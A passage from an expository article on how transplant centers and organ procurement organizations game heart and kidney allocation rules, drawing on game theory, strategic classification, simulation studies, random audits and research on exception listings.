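A's patient is better off with the pump whatever B does. The patient can expect 7 years instead of 5 if B doesn't use a pump, and 4 instead of 2 if B does. B faces the same choice, so both centers use pumps. The two patients are then ranked as before, but each can expect 4 years instead of the 5 they would have without pumps. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If one center refuses on principle and the other doesn't, the first center's patient can expect 2 years, the worst result in the table.

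The outcome depends on how dangerous the pump is. Moving from a 50% to an 80% chance of a heart is worth 3 years, so if the pump shortened life by more than 3 years, neither center would use it on a patient who didn't need it. Anagnostides and colleagues use the economist Michael Spence's theory of signaling to argue that a pump is a reliable sign of urgency only if its risks deter doctors from using it on less urgent patients. They think the 2018 heart rules made the jump from status 4 to status 2 worth more than the risk for some patients. An exception request doesn't carry even that risk, so only the review board limits its use.

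Transplant centers could agree to stop using pumps that aren't medically necessary, but they would have trouble checking whether their rivals complied. *Aligning provider incentives to improve primary healthcare delivery in the United States*, which applies the same game to payments for family doctors, links the result to the game being played only once. Transplant centers compete year after year, so each could hold back as long as the others did. To check that the others were holding back, they would have to judge whether a rival's pump was medically necessary, which is hard even with the patient's records.

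The harm may also spread beyond the waiting list. After doctors in Germany exaggerated how sick their liver patients were, donation rates fell by 20 to 40 percent, according to OPTN. That scandal involved false data, which most people would judge more harshly than the questionable use of a pump. OPTN also concedes that no study had measured how common waiting-list manipulation is, and the two-center game predicts what centers will do but doesn't measure how often they do it.

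### Strategic classification

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. The better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a rephrasing, as Frankel and Kartik (2019) note in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Goodhart's original version describes the problem with heart allocation quite precisely. While doctors used a risky treatment only on very sick patients, the treatment predicted death. Once it also gave patients priority for a heart, doctors had a reason to use it on other patients, and it became a weaker predictor of death.

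This happened with pulmonary artery catheters, tubes that measure pressure in and around the heart, which once helped qualify US patients for the top tier of the heart transplant waiting list. In a 2013 editorial reproduced in the blog post *gaming waiting list for heart transplant* (2016), Lynne Warner Stevenson recalls that the transplant community had expected doctors to use the catheters only when death was close, because they were inconvenient, costly and dangerous. Instead, doctors came to overuse them. Some patients' blood vessels became too damaged for another catheter, and this became one of the main grounds for an exception. Doctors had almost never seen the complication on the waiting list before catheters earned priority, so using them to gain priority had created new edge cases. Matthew Movsesian, in a radio commentary carried by KENW (2016), warned that the balloon-pump criteria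 then under discussion would be just as easy to game, and balloon-pump use did rise sharply after they took effect.

Computer scientists study this behavior under the name *strategic classification*. In the model of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, one player publishes a rule for sorting people, and a second player sees the rule and may pay to change the data before the sorting happens. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) writes the second player's problem compactly:

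choose x′ to maximize γ × f(x′) − c(x, x′)

For a transplant center, x is a patient's data without gaming and x′ is what the center could change them to. Let f(x′) be 1 if the changed data qualify the patient for the higher tier and 0 if they don't. The higher tier is worth γ to the center, and c is the total burden of the change, including the medical risk. If a patient doesn't already qualify, the center alters the data whenever the smallest c that would qualify the patient is less than γ.

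Suppose 100 patients have true urgency scores from 1 to 100, one at each score, and the higher tier starts at 60. Getting a patient into the tier is worth 6 units, and each point added to the patient's apparent urgency subtracts half a unit. Raising a patient by 11 points leaves a net gain of half a unit, and raising one by 12 leaves none. Centers therefore upgrade the patients whose true scores are 49 to 59, and the tier grows from 41 patients to 52, of whom 11 don't belong there.

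A designer who anticipates this can raise the cutoff to 71. Centers then upgrade the patients at 60 to 70, but those below 60 are too far from the cutoff to be worth upgrading, so the tier again contains the right 41 people. Hardt and colleagues prove that such corrections can come close to the best possible accuracy for a broad class of cost functions, though the problem is computationally intractable for cost functions in general. But they judge the designer only on accuracy. In the example, 11 patients who already deserved their place must now undergo unnecessary treatment to get it, and a patient at 65 whose doctors refuse to provide that treatment is excluded.

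*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either fake their data or really improve, and finds that those nearest the threshold prefer low-effort manipulation. In other fields, a good rule can at least encourage improvement, for example by getting borrowers to pay their debts. Medicine lacks this option, because a transplant candidate can honestly become more urgent only by getting sicker.

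Keeping the rule secret would not help much either. Hardt and colleagues observe that rules leak and that outsiders can work them out from the results, and *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) predicts that people will still manipulate their data when they cannot see the rule. Transplant centers have to know the criteria anyway, because they fill in the forms.

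### What a continuous score changes

A continuous score like the one for lungs has no cutoffs, so a small change in treatment brings only a small change in priority and cannot move a patient ahead of hundreds of others. However, any patient can now gain priority from an extra point, including those who were nowhere near a cutoff before.

Frankel and Kartik analyze a score that gives a feature the weight β. With their symbol for gaming ability changed to g, the feature that the designer observes is:

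observed value = true value + m × β × g

Here m reflects how easily anyone can change the feature, and g reflects how able or willing this particular center is to change it. Manipulation grows in proportion to the weight, β. If m and β are both 1, a patient with a true value of 55 at a cautious center (g = 2) has an observed value of 57, while a patient with a true value of 50 at an aggressive center (g = 10) has an observed value of 60, so the less urgent patient goes first. If β falls to 0.5, the observed values are 56 and 55, and the more urgent patient goes first.

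They advise giving manipulable data less weight than the data seem to deserve. In their example, a designer who keeps refitting the model as behavior changes settles on a weight of 0.7. The best weight might be 0.6, even though a fresh analysis would then give 0.75. The designer has to keep the lower weight anyway, because raising it would bring the manipulation back. The drawback is that the score also gives less weight to a pump in a patient who really needs one, and has to rely more on other features.

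Refitting may not even lead to a stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that change the behavior they are trying to predict. Repeated refitting always reaches a stable model when people respond weakly enough to each change. Just beyond that point, finding a stable model can be as hard as finding an equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This is a worst-case result, and heart allocation may be easier, but a new model won't necessarily correct itself once it has enough data on how centers respond.

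### Proposals for heart allocation

Anagnostides and colleagues want allocation models that account for these responses from the start. They mainly recommend judging urgency more by features that are hard to manipulate and less by devices and waiting time. Waiting time breaks ties within a heart tier, which gives centers a reason to list patients early. It also doesn't help patients who get worse quickly. Of the most urgent heart candidates who died waiting between 2010 and 2024, 13.7% died within a week of listing.

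They suggest using causal inference to find the features that drive urgency, and random audits to discourage gaming. Doctors could still choose any pump they liked, but the choice would raise a patient's priority less. Devices do carry information about how sick someone is, though, so a model that ignores them needs a substitute. Blood tests are an obvious candidate, but the MELD score, which uses them, still takes treatment into account by adding points for dialysis.

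Anagnostides and colleagues would no longer let the OPO decide when to skip the list for an organ in danger of going to waste. Instead, the OPO would have to skip the list once fixed conditions were met, such as the organ going without a blood supply for longer than a set limit. It would then offer the organ under a published regional rule, for example to every center within a certain distance, and could no longer pick a favored center. Anagnostides and colleagues say machine learning could help set the limit, perhaps using images of a heart kept working outside the body, but that hardly anyone has studied the problem.

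They also want objective criteria for joining and leaving the waiting list. A center can protect its ratings by turning away risky patients, or by removing a dying patient as too sick before the death counts against it. About 20% of the heart candidates in their data left the list for reasons other than death or a transplant. Centers recorded more than a third of these as too sick and nearly a third as "Other". These figures don't show that any removal was improper, but outsiders have little way to check. They propose a standard risk model to estimate what would have happened to the patients whom centers refused or removed. Building it would require outcome data on people who never joined the list.

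A center's right to refuse an organ is the hardest discretion to replace. Anagnostides and colleagues raise the possibility of abolishing it but acknowledge considerable obstacles. A milder version would penalize centers that turn down too many usable organs, or give credits to those that accept more. Anagnostides and colleagues would also change the performance ratings, which now encourage centers to avoid risk, and replace the twice-yearly reports with continuous monitoring so that centers cannot time their risks around a deadline.

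### Simulating better rules

Much of the evidence that better rules would help comes from a simulator. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, built it from US registry data going back to 1987. One model predicts how long a new heart will last in a given patient, a second how long the patient would survive without it, and a third whether the center will accept the offer. The simplest new policy gives each heart to the patient with the largest difference between the first two predictions. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score allocates livers in much the same way.

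The table shows the predicted life-years gained from the transplants in three months of 2019. The rules in the middle rows keep the six statuses but use predicted benefit to break ties, to exclude transplants that the model predicts will shorten a patient's life, or both.

| Policy | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six statuses as they stood | 932 | 1,081 | 1,039 |
| With ties broken by predicted benefit | 952 | 1,257 | 1,149 |
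| With predicted losses ruled out | 1,151 | 1,289 | 1,380 |
| With both changes | 1,236 | 1,523 | 1,588 |
| Largest predicted benefit first | 1,317 | 1,638 | 1,644 |

Over the three months, ranking by benefit gained about 51% more life-years than the existing rules. The six-status system with both changes closed more than four-fifths of that gap, so most of the improvement came from adding survival predictions and did not require removing the tiers.

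The size of the gain is doubtful because the simulator used the same predictions to choose the patients and to score the results, which favors any policy that maximizes those predictions. The prediction of how long a heart would last was also weak. Its C-index was 0.600, meaning it ranked only 60% of comparable pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. The existing rules aim mainly to prevent deaths on the waiting list, as the paper acknowledges, but the table doesn't measure those deaths. When a new policy departed from history and a patient's real record ran out, the simulator assumed that the patient's condition stayed the same. The paper says that its goal is not to make policy recommendations.

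In another experiment, the benefit-based policy gained roughly 23% more life-years when the simulated centers had to accept every heart than when they refused hearts at the usual rate. That would be a very large loss from a single kind of judgment. But a surgeon may refuse a heart because of a defect that the registry doesn't record, and the simulator would count that heart as a good one. If such refusals are common, the true gain from forced acceptance is smaller, and forced acceptance could even lose life-years. Anagnostides and colleagues now say that refusals may partly make up for a poor ranking, and they expect forced acceptance to help only when combined with a better ranking.

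Later work tried to make the policies account for future donors. Suppose a type O heart, which anyone can receive, would do slightly more good in a patient with type AB blood than in one with type O. If the AB patient gets it and the next heart is type A, the type O patient cannot use that heart and it is wasted. If the type O patient gets the first heart, the AB patient can use the second. In an example from *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), the first approach yields 10 units of benefit and the second yields 19. A first attempt, in the 2025 simulations, adjusted each candidate's score by blood type and gained about 31 life-years a month, or 1.6%. In the 2026 paper, a more flexible model, trained to imitate a planner who knew every future donor, achieved 95% of an upper bound on what was possible.

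None of these simulations includes centers that change their behavior in response to the new rule. Zilberstein and colleagues leave incentives in heart allocation to future work. Their group warns most clearly about gaming but has not yet shown that its own policies would still work if centers gamed them.

### Objections and the example of kidney exchange

Anagnostides and colleagues concede three objections to designing rules around incentives, besides the argument that clinicians catch what models miss. First, mathematics limits what any rule can do. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, for example, implies that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards people for misstating their preferences. Second, OPOs and centers may have motives that the designer doesn't know about. Third, clinicians may not trust a rule they cannot understand, and so could keep gaming it by habit even where doing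 so no longer helps them.

Anagnostides and colleagues reply that rules should be tested extensively before they are used. They point to kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors with one another. Modern exchanges find the swaps with optimization software whose details clinicians cannot follow. Clinicians accepted the software over simpler rules they could follow fully because it worked better and extensive testing had built their trust. Anagnostides and colleagues also cite government auctions of radio spectrum, where theory led to large practical gains.

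Kidney exchange is good evidence that doctors will accept an opaque algorithm, but much weaker evidence that a well-designed one stops centers from acting in their own interest. The same paper's appendix describes a fragmented market in which hospitals arrange most swaps themselves and may keep the easy matches in-house while sending the hard ones to the shared pool. One result, the World Economic Forum (2019) reported, is that 22.8% of type O donors in single-hospital networks gave to a recipient with another blood type, compared with 6.5% in the largest US network. Type O kidneys are especially valuable because people with type O blood can receive kidneys only from type O donors.

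Trust was also easier to win in kidney exchange. A swap gives kidneys to people who had a donor they couldn't use, so most participants gain from a better algorithm. On a waiting list for hearts, each improvement in the ranking moves someone down, and that person will want an explanation.

### Judgment in the inputs and weights

Even a system with no exceptions would rely heavily on human judgment. People have to decide what the rule should achieve, which facts count, how far ahead to predict and how much weight to give each goal. In the United States, each organ has its own committee to make these decisions, as *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness* explains, so the balance between urgency and benefit differs from one organ to another.

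Centers can pursue their interests here too. OPTN has asked the transplant community to compare pairs of attributes, such as blood type and distance, to help set weights for continuous distribution. Anagnostides and colleagues expect staff at small rural centers to favor sharing organs over long distances and staff at urban centers to oppose it, with both claiming to serve the public good. Centers may also argue for one-year or five-year survival, whichever makes their own results look better. A tentative survey for hearts gave 13.9% of the weight to having once been a living donor. Past donation makes no sense as a measure of need, though rewarding it might encourage more people to donate.

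In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people only about goals and let a computer work out the policy to meet them. They showed participants pairs of results for the whole system, such as one with more life-years and another with fewer deaths on the waiting list, and asked which they preferred. About 40 such questions were enough to estimate a person's weights for six goals. On average, life-years gained per donor got a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28 and the chance of a transplant within a year 0.12. The other three goals, two about disadvantaged patients and one about travel distance, shared the rest. In simulations judged by these weights, the existing heart allocation rules achieved 66% of what a planner with perfect foresight could have achieved, and the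 group's optimized policy achieved 95%.

Asking people to weigh goals is a clear improvement on asking whether blood type matters more than distance, which few people could answer sensibly. But the weights came from 26 people in academic communities, and they disagreed a lot. The weight for waiting-list survival averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The researchers chose the six goals with clinical experts and then averaged the answers, which they acknowledge is only one way to combine them. The resulting policy raised predicted life-years per donor from 4.5 to 10.1. Survival on the waiting list was almost unchanged, at 87.4% against 87.3%, so someone who cared mainly about preventing deaths on the list would see little reason to switch.

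Judgment is still harder to use in one patient's favor once it is part of a rule. A committee that sets a weight usually doesn't know which patients will gain, and it has to publish its decision and apply it to every center alike. A doctor cannot move one patient up the list by arguing harder. But a bad choice, such as the five-year limit in the UK's liver score, also applies to everyone, and clinicians can't undo it for an individual patient.

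## The case for discretion within set limits

A middle position lets clinicians depart from the model, but under rules set in advance for when they may do so, who checks them and what they must record. Its supporters accept that models are wrong about some patients and that centers without limits will favor their own patients. They hope that limits can block most departures that serve only a center's interests and allow most that correct a real error. The review boards for liver exceptions already work roughly this way. Much of the newer thinking concerns kidneys, where the dispute is over when an OPO may skip candidates to save an organ.

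### When overrides do more good than harm

Call any departure from the model's ranking an *override*, whether a doctor obtains an exception or an OPO skips the list. Suppose that a share *q* of overrides is justified, that each justified one gains *b* life-years, and that each unjustified one costs *h*. Both figures are net totals for everyone affected, including the patients who move down. The average gain per override is then:

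q × b − (1 − q) × h

This is above zero when q × (b + h) is greater than h, so overrides help on balance when:

q > h / (b + h)

If a justified override does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, more than half must be justified for overrides to help on balance. If it does three times as much good, more than a quarter is enough.

In the earlier example, doctors make 40 justified requests for exceptions and 95 unjustified ones. Suppose a justified exception gains 2 life-years and an unjustified one loses 1. Granting every request then does more good than harm only if more than a third of the requests are justified, and here only about 30% are. It gains 80 life-years and loses 95, which is worse than allowing no exceptions. Now suppose doctors must cite a specific medical finding, and this requirement blocks 10 of the justified requests and 76 of the unjustified ones. The remaining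 exceptions gain 60 life-years and lose 19. The requirement excludes 10 patients for whom the model is wrong, but it turns a net loss of 15 life-years into a net gain of 41.

A regulator would need to apply this test to each category of override separately, because overrides can pass on average even when one category fails. Measuring *q* is harder, since nobody sees what would have happened without the override. People also disagree about *b* and *h*, because both depend on how much weight a person gives to fairness as well as to years of life.

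### Lists that adapt to new information

OPTN has been drafting limits of this kind for kidneys. Under a proposal its kidney committee discussed (OPTN, 2025), an OPO would first have to get an answer for every candidate in certain high-priority groups. It could then speed up the placement if the kidney had spent six hours in cold storage, or if the donor met at least two of five criteria: age 60 or older, over five years of high blood pressure, over five years of diabetes, death declared after the heart stopped, and a biopsy showing scars in more than 10% of the filters of both kidneys. *The ETKidney simulator* (2025) describes a computer model of kidney allocation in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. The model uses a simpler trigger, switching to non-standard allocation after a set number of refusals.

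An auditor can easily check whether an OPO met such conditions. But facts about the donor may be a poor guide to which kidneys are hard to place. An earlier US trial sped up offers according to the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), a percentile based on ten facts about the donor, with lower figures for better kidneys. Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys* that the trial did not increase the use of kidneys.

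In *Out of Sequence Offers*, Ashlagi and Roth (2026) propose an *adaptive list* instead. At present the computer ranks candidates once, using what the OPO knows before surgeons recover the kidney. If the donor was young, young candidates tend to come first. A biopsy may then show the kidney is in poor condition, but the OPO still has to offer it to those candidates. Their surgeons mostly decline and wait for a better one, and the kidney deteriorates in the meantime.

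With an adaptive list, the OPO would make the first offer as it does now. After each refusal, the computer would update its estimates of the kidney's quality and of the risk that nobody will use it, then rerank the remaining candidates accordingly. The OPO would then offer the kidney to whoever ranked first. An older patient willing to accept a mediocre kidney could move up quickly. The OPO would not be skipping anybody, because a published formula would set the order at every step.

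Refusals are informative if one separates those a center makes for a single patient from those it makes for several of its patients at once. Ashlagi and Roth report how often kidneys from 2022 and 2023 went unused, broken down by the refusals that arrived before recovery.

| Refusals before recovery | Kidneys not used |
|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One center refuses for a single patient | 12% |
| One center refuses for several patients at once | 35% |
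| Five centers each refuse for several patients at once | 88% |

A surgeon's refusal of a kidney for a single patient is a good sign about the kidney, because Ashlagi and Roth suggest that surgeons may consider the particular patient only after deciding that the kidney would suit someone. A refusal for several patients suggests a problem with the kidney itself. Even among kidneys in the best fifth by KDPI, those with at least three refusals of this second kind were placed in about the same pattern as kidneys between the 61st and 85th percentiles. If such a kidney came from a healthy 35-year-old donor, it might have to wait the full six hours under OPTN's proposed criteria.

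Guan and colleagues tested whether a model could use these signals in time. They trained it on 19,695 donors and tested it on 6,090 later ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random donor whose kidneys went unused than to a random donor whose kidneys were used. The AUC was 0.87 with only the facts known before the first offer. Adding the refusals up to the moment the kidneys lost their blood supply raised it to 0.90. A model that used the biopsy results available three hours later, but not the refusals, reached only 0.88. So an OPO could identify many hard-to-place kidneys before the biopsy came back.

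An adaptive list still relies on clinical judgment, since each refusal is a surgeon's decision. It pools the judgments of many centers and doesn't let any single OPO act on its own opinion. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because surgeons may have noticed damage or unusual anatomy that the registry does not record, though they accept that refusals may also reflect biases. Refusals also don't prove that a kidney is bad. Guan and colleagues cite evidence that surgeons in France successfully transplant many kidneys of the kind that go unused in the United States. If American surgeons are too cautious, a model trained on their refusals will reproduce that caution.

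Centers might also refuse kidneys differently once refusals affect the ranking. A center whose patients would do well on the revised list would have a reason to trigger the revision early. Ashlagi and Roth want regular experiments partly because they expect people to respond to new rules. They also warn against sending each kidney to whoever is most likely to accept it, because a small number of centers already perform most of the out-of-sequence transplants.

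Offering a kidney to several candidates at once would save time too. In simulations from *A Simulation-Optimization Framework To Improve The Organ Transplantation Offering System* (2022), 80.8% of kidneys were used when each was offered to one candidate at a time, and 84.8% were used when each was offered to 15 at a time. The paper's own policy did almost as well, at 84.7%, and produced 1,417 fewer "disappointed" offers. Large batches make more work for surgeons, who have to evaluate kidneys that may then go to somebody else.

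The United Kingdom already has a fast-track scheme that opens a kidney to all centers after a few refusals related to the organ. But the UK has only 12 kidney centers, while the United States has more than 200. An open offer also lets the accepting center choose which of its own patients gets the kidney, and it may pick a favorite. Ashlagi and Roth would instead have centers accept on behalf of particular patients and give the kidney to the highest-ranked of them. OPTN (2026) discussed a similar idea in January, in which several centers would evaluate a kidney at the same time but it would still be allocated in match-run order.

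### Deferring to people when the model is uncertain

Another approach is to let a model decide the clear cases and send the others to a person. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate*, built such a system to decide whether a kidney should leave the standard sequence. They used records of 143,821 US kidneys and kept 21,574 for the final test. The system estimates the probability that a center will accept the kidney for one of the first 100 candidates on the match run. Centers accepted 65.5% of the test kidneys for one of those candidates.

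Keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence costs 1 unit, because nobody may use it. Sending an easy one out of sequence costs β units, because it unfairly passes over candidates. The expected cost of staying in sequence is therefore 1 − p, and the expected cost of leaving it is β × p. Leaving is cheaper when:

p < 1 / (1 + β)

This is the break-even rule with b = 1 and h = β. An override is justified if the kidney is hard to place, so q is 1 − p.

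Pollack and colleagues mainly use β = 0.5, which treats sending an easy-to-place kidney out of sequence as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place one in. Kidneys then skip the list if their chance of early acceptance is below two-thirds. This is rather permissive, because a kidney with a 60% chance would skip the list even though the standard sequence would usually have found a recipient soon enough. Someone who thought the unfairness of skipping the list was twice as bad as the risk of losing a kidney would set β = 2, which lowers the threshold to one-third.

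The threshold also depends on counting every late placement as a failure. Of the kidneys still unplaced after the first 100 candidates, about 58% were eventually discarded, and the rest went to candidates further down the list. Pollack and colleagues regard those late placements as close calls worth avoiding. But if only a kidney saved from discard counts as a gain, *b* falls to about 0.58, even if skipping the list saves every kidney that would have been discarded. With β still at 0.5, the threshold drops from 67% to 54%.

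The system groups each kidney with similar past ones and calculates a 99% interval for the group's rate of early acceptance, rather than relying on a single estimate of *p*. The kidney stays in sequence if the whole interval is above the threshold and leaves the sequence if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the model gives no recommendation.

Suppose that 100 past kidneys fit a description and centers accepted 60 of them early. The interval runs from about 47% to 72%, which includes 67%, so there is too little evidence to decide. If centers had accepted 600 out of 1,000, the same rate, the interval would run from 56% to 64%. That is entirely below 67%, so the kidney would leave the sequence.

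Two models group the kidneys. One is a decision tree, which sorts every kidney into exactly one group through a series of yes-or-no questions. The other is a set of 80 overlapping rules taken from a much larger model. If a kidney fits several rules, the system combines their intervals into one wide interval. If it fits none, the rule set gives no recommendation. The system acts when both models recommend the same thing or when only one makes a recommendation. Otherwise it defers. In the test, it resolved 93.5% of kidneys by explicit rules and deferred 6.5%.

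Among the better-quality test kidneys that were historically discarded, the system would have sent 70% out of sequence. That alone would not have saved them, because a center would still have had to accept each one, and the system does not choose where a kidney should go.

### Confident mistakes

In the test, Pollack and colleagues used XGBoost, a more complex and less transparent model, in place of experts to review the deferred kidneys. The study shows that a system can pick out a small set of kidneys for review, but not that people would make good decisions about them. OPO staff might do better than XGBoost because they know about missed flights or surgical damage, which the registry often doesn't record. They might also do worse, since they work at night under time pressure and have their own reasons to place a kidney quickly.

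The table compares the accuracy of the different kinds of decision. A decision is correct if it kept a kidney in sequence when a center had accepted it early, or sent it out of sequence when none had.

| Basis for the decision | Share of kidneys | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Both models, in agreement | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Decision tree only | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Rule set only | 6.4% | 60.6% |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 6.5% | 70.4% |

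The system did worst where only one model made a recommendation, and it treated those cases as settled. They were hard for any model, since XGBoost got only about 65% of them right, but the explicit rules did even worse. In about two-thirds of the cases that the decision tree decided alone, the kidney fitted none of the usable rules in the other set, which could have served as a warning that it was unusual. Requiring both models to agree would have lowered the average cost of the decisions by about 5% but tripled the share of kidneys needing review, to 20.6%.

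The intervals also don't account for later changes in practice. The share of kidneys that centers accepted early fell from 71.8% in 2016–2019 to 57.8% in 2023–2025. Suppose centers accepted 600 of 800 past kidneys of some type, or 75%. The interval runs from about 71% to 79%, which is above the threshold. If the true rate has since fallen by 14 points to 61%, these kidneys should now leave the sequence, but they would stay in under the old interval. Pollack and colleagues included the year of recovery as a possible input to their models, which helps account for past changes but not future ones.

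A similar problem arises when the model does not use a relevant fact. A kidney with a badly damaged artery may match hundreds of normal kidneys on every recorded measure, so it is grouped with them and gets the same narrow interval. The interval describes the precision of the model's estimate of the group's average, so it does not show how much this kidney differs from the group. Deferral of this kind catches borderline cases and those with little data, but it would miss some of the patients and organs that defenders of discretion worry about most.

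The training data had a related gap. Pollack and colleagues excluded 16,056 kidneys from donors with a record of out-of-sequence placement to study acceptance under the standard order. That was reasonable for estimating *p*, but it removed many of the kidneys that OPO staff had thought needed special handling.

A model can also predict centers' behavior correctly when that behavior is mistaken. To check for this, Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 compare the system's 113 rules with 20 publications it had chosen. The agent suggested keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to physicians and considering reversing eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with high creatinine. Centers often refuse these kidneys, but recent studies suggest that some of them work well after a transplant because the donor's kidney injury was temporary. More data on past refusals would only strengthen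 the model's prediction that centers will refuse such kidneys. Reversing the rules would not help much unless surgeons changed their minds, since the kidneys would stay in sequence while one center after another turned them down.

Clinicians therefore need a way to raise a case themselves, by naming the fact that sets it apart, even when the model gives a confident answer. But this brings back the incentive to invent or exaggerate such facts.

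### Random audits

Audits could reduce that incentive without requiring a panel to examine every case. Gaming stops paying when:

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from gaming

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by lying about assets, at a cost of 0.2 plus another 2 if caught. If the lender catches 5% of lies, the expected cost of lying is 0.3, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

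The same calculation applies to the two heart centers that can each give a patient an unnecessary pump. A pump gives a center's patient two more expected years of life, whatever the other center does. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the center would hold back only if it regarded the penalty as equivalent to losing 40 life-years. If the chance is 40%, 5 life-years would be enough. If auditors can recognize only half of the unnecessary pumps they examine, they have to audit 80% of cases to catch 40% of those pumps.

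Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, study an agency that gives a scarce resource to the *k* people with the highest scores and can audit *B* of them. A person caught lying loses the resource and pays a fine worth *c* times its value. Honesty is then always the best choice if:

(1 + c) × B / k ≥ 1

If the agency audits 50 of 100 recipients, a fine equal to the value of the resource is enough to deter false claims. If it audits 10, the fine has to be nine times the value. Auditing recipients at random is close to optimal in this setting, because concentrating on one kind of claim would make other false claims less likely to be caught.

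Their agency audits people before it allocates anything. A heart can't be taken back after a transplant, so if the audit comes later, the "1 +" drops out of the formula and the fine for 50 audits has to double. This is a strong reason to check a claim before the transplant where time allows. Fines that large would also be hard to impose on a hospital that other patients depend on.

Anagnostides and colleagues, who propose random audits for heart devices, note that even a few checks can be very effective in theory, but caution that badly designed audits could backfire. False accusations are one way this could happen. Suppose that auditors recognize half of the unnecessary pumps they examine but also condemn 5% of the necessary ones. To remove the two-year gain from gaming, the audit rate times the penalty has to equal 4 life-years. An honest doctor then faces an expected penalty of 0.2 life-years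 for each pump. Doubling the audits would double this burden without preventing any more gaming. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, too, the best level of auditing is the one that just deters gaming. They also find that an organization that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while society does better with more checks and milder penalties.

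These auditing mistakes would probably harm unusual patients most, because a sound decision about such a patient can look like gaming. If auditors wrongly condemned 30% of these decisions, the expected penalty would rise to 1.2 life-years. A cautious doctor might then withhold a pump that would have given such a patient an extra year. Auditors could reduce this risk by judging the reason the doctor recorded at the time and by consulting a specialist in the patient's disease.

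Organizations respond to being watched. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, OPOs skipped candidates in 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024 and 15.2% by June 2025. Anagnostides and colleagues put the figure at 9% by early 2026 and credit federal scrutiny for the fall. That scrutiny was general pressure rather than random auditing, and it may have discouraged justified overrides along with unjustified ones.

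### What has to be recorded

Nobody can estimate the share of justified overrides without a record of the failures. Suppose an OPO tries to place 100 kidneys out of sequence and succeeds with 40. If the data include only the successes, every recorded attempt appears to have saved a kidney. The US data have worked roughly this way. Guan and colleagues note that the records include out-of-sequence attempts only for kidneys that surgeons eventually transplanted, and Ashlagi and Roth add that open offers leave no record when no center accepts them.

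Even the successful attempts can be hard to trace. The Alliance explains that OPTN identifies them from codes that OPO staff enter for the candidates they bypassed. Staff have up to 30 days to enter these codes. When OPTN's kidney committee discussed this delay, the vice chair pointed out that an OPO might phone a center with an out-of-sequence offer that the data would never capture (OPTN, 2025).

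OPTN has since drafted a standard definition of an organ offer. A valid offer would have to go through its computer system, name the donor and the candidate, and carry a time stamp. The board of OPTN (2026) heard in April that the definition would cover all offers, including those for organs that nobody transplants, and that a working group had designed a framework for auditing departures from the match run. Several parts of the plan were still in development or on hold, some because they need major changes to the computer system.

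## Are patients granted exceptions sicker than their scores suggest?

When a hospital requests a status 2 exception for a heart patient who meets only the status 4 criteria, it is predicting that the patient is in about as much danger as others in status 2. Researchers can check such predictions by counting how many patients die waiting, but they need thousands of cases, because one patient's death or survival doesn't show how much danger that patient was in.

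Researchers can compare patients who have exceptions with the patients who already hold the priority the hospital requested, or with the patients whom the exception lets them overtake. The two comparisons may give different answers. In an invented example, 3% of standard status 2 patients and 0.5% of status 4 patients die each week, and hospitals move a group with a 2% weekly risk from status 4 to status 2. The hospitals have exaggerated, because these patients are less sick than standard status 2 patients. But status 4 suited them even worse, because they were four times as likely to die as the other patients in it.

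The heart rule requires comparing exception patients with their peers. The number of deaths on the list depends more on how they compare with the patients they overtake, but peers matter too, because an exception patient competes for hearts with everyone in the new tier. Some of those hearts would otherwise have gone to someone with the 3% risk.

### Two verdicts on adult hearts

Johnson, Ahn and colleagues (2023), in *Association of High-Priority Exceptions with Waitlist Mortality Among Heart Transplant Candidates*, followed 12,458 adults who joined the heart list between October 2018 and December 2021. Patients with exceptions died at 0.55 times the rate of patients who met the standard criteria for the same status. This *hazard ratio* was 0.49 in status 1 and 0.39 in status 2. Johnson and colleagues concluded that exception patients are, on average, less urgent than those who meet the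 criteria.

Coemans and colleagues used national records with another year of listings and concluded that exceptions in the top two statuses are appropriately placed. The table shows how fast patients in their study died or left the list as too sick or unsuitable, relative to patients in status 6. The last column comes from a third study, *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes during two heart allocation policy periods* (Golbus, Ahn and colleagues, 2023).

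| Heart status | Standard patients | Exception patients | Exception relative to standard | Same ratio in Golbus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.51 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.57 | 1.40 |

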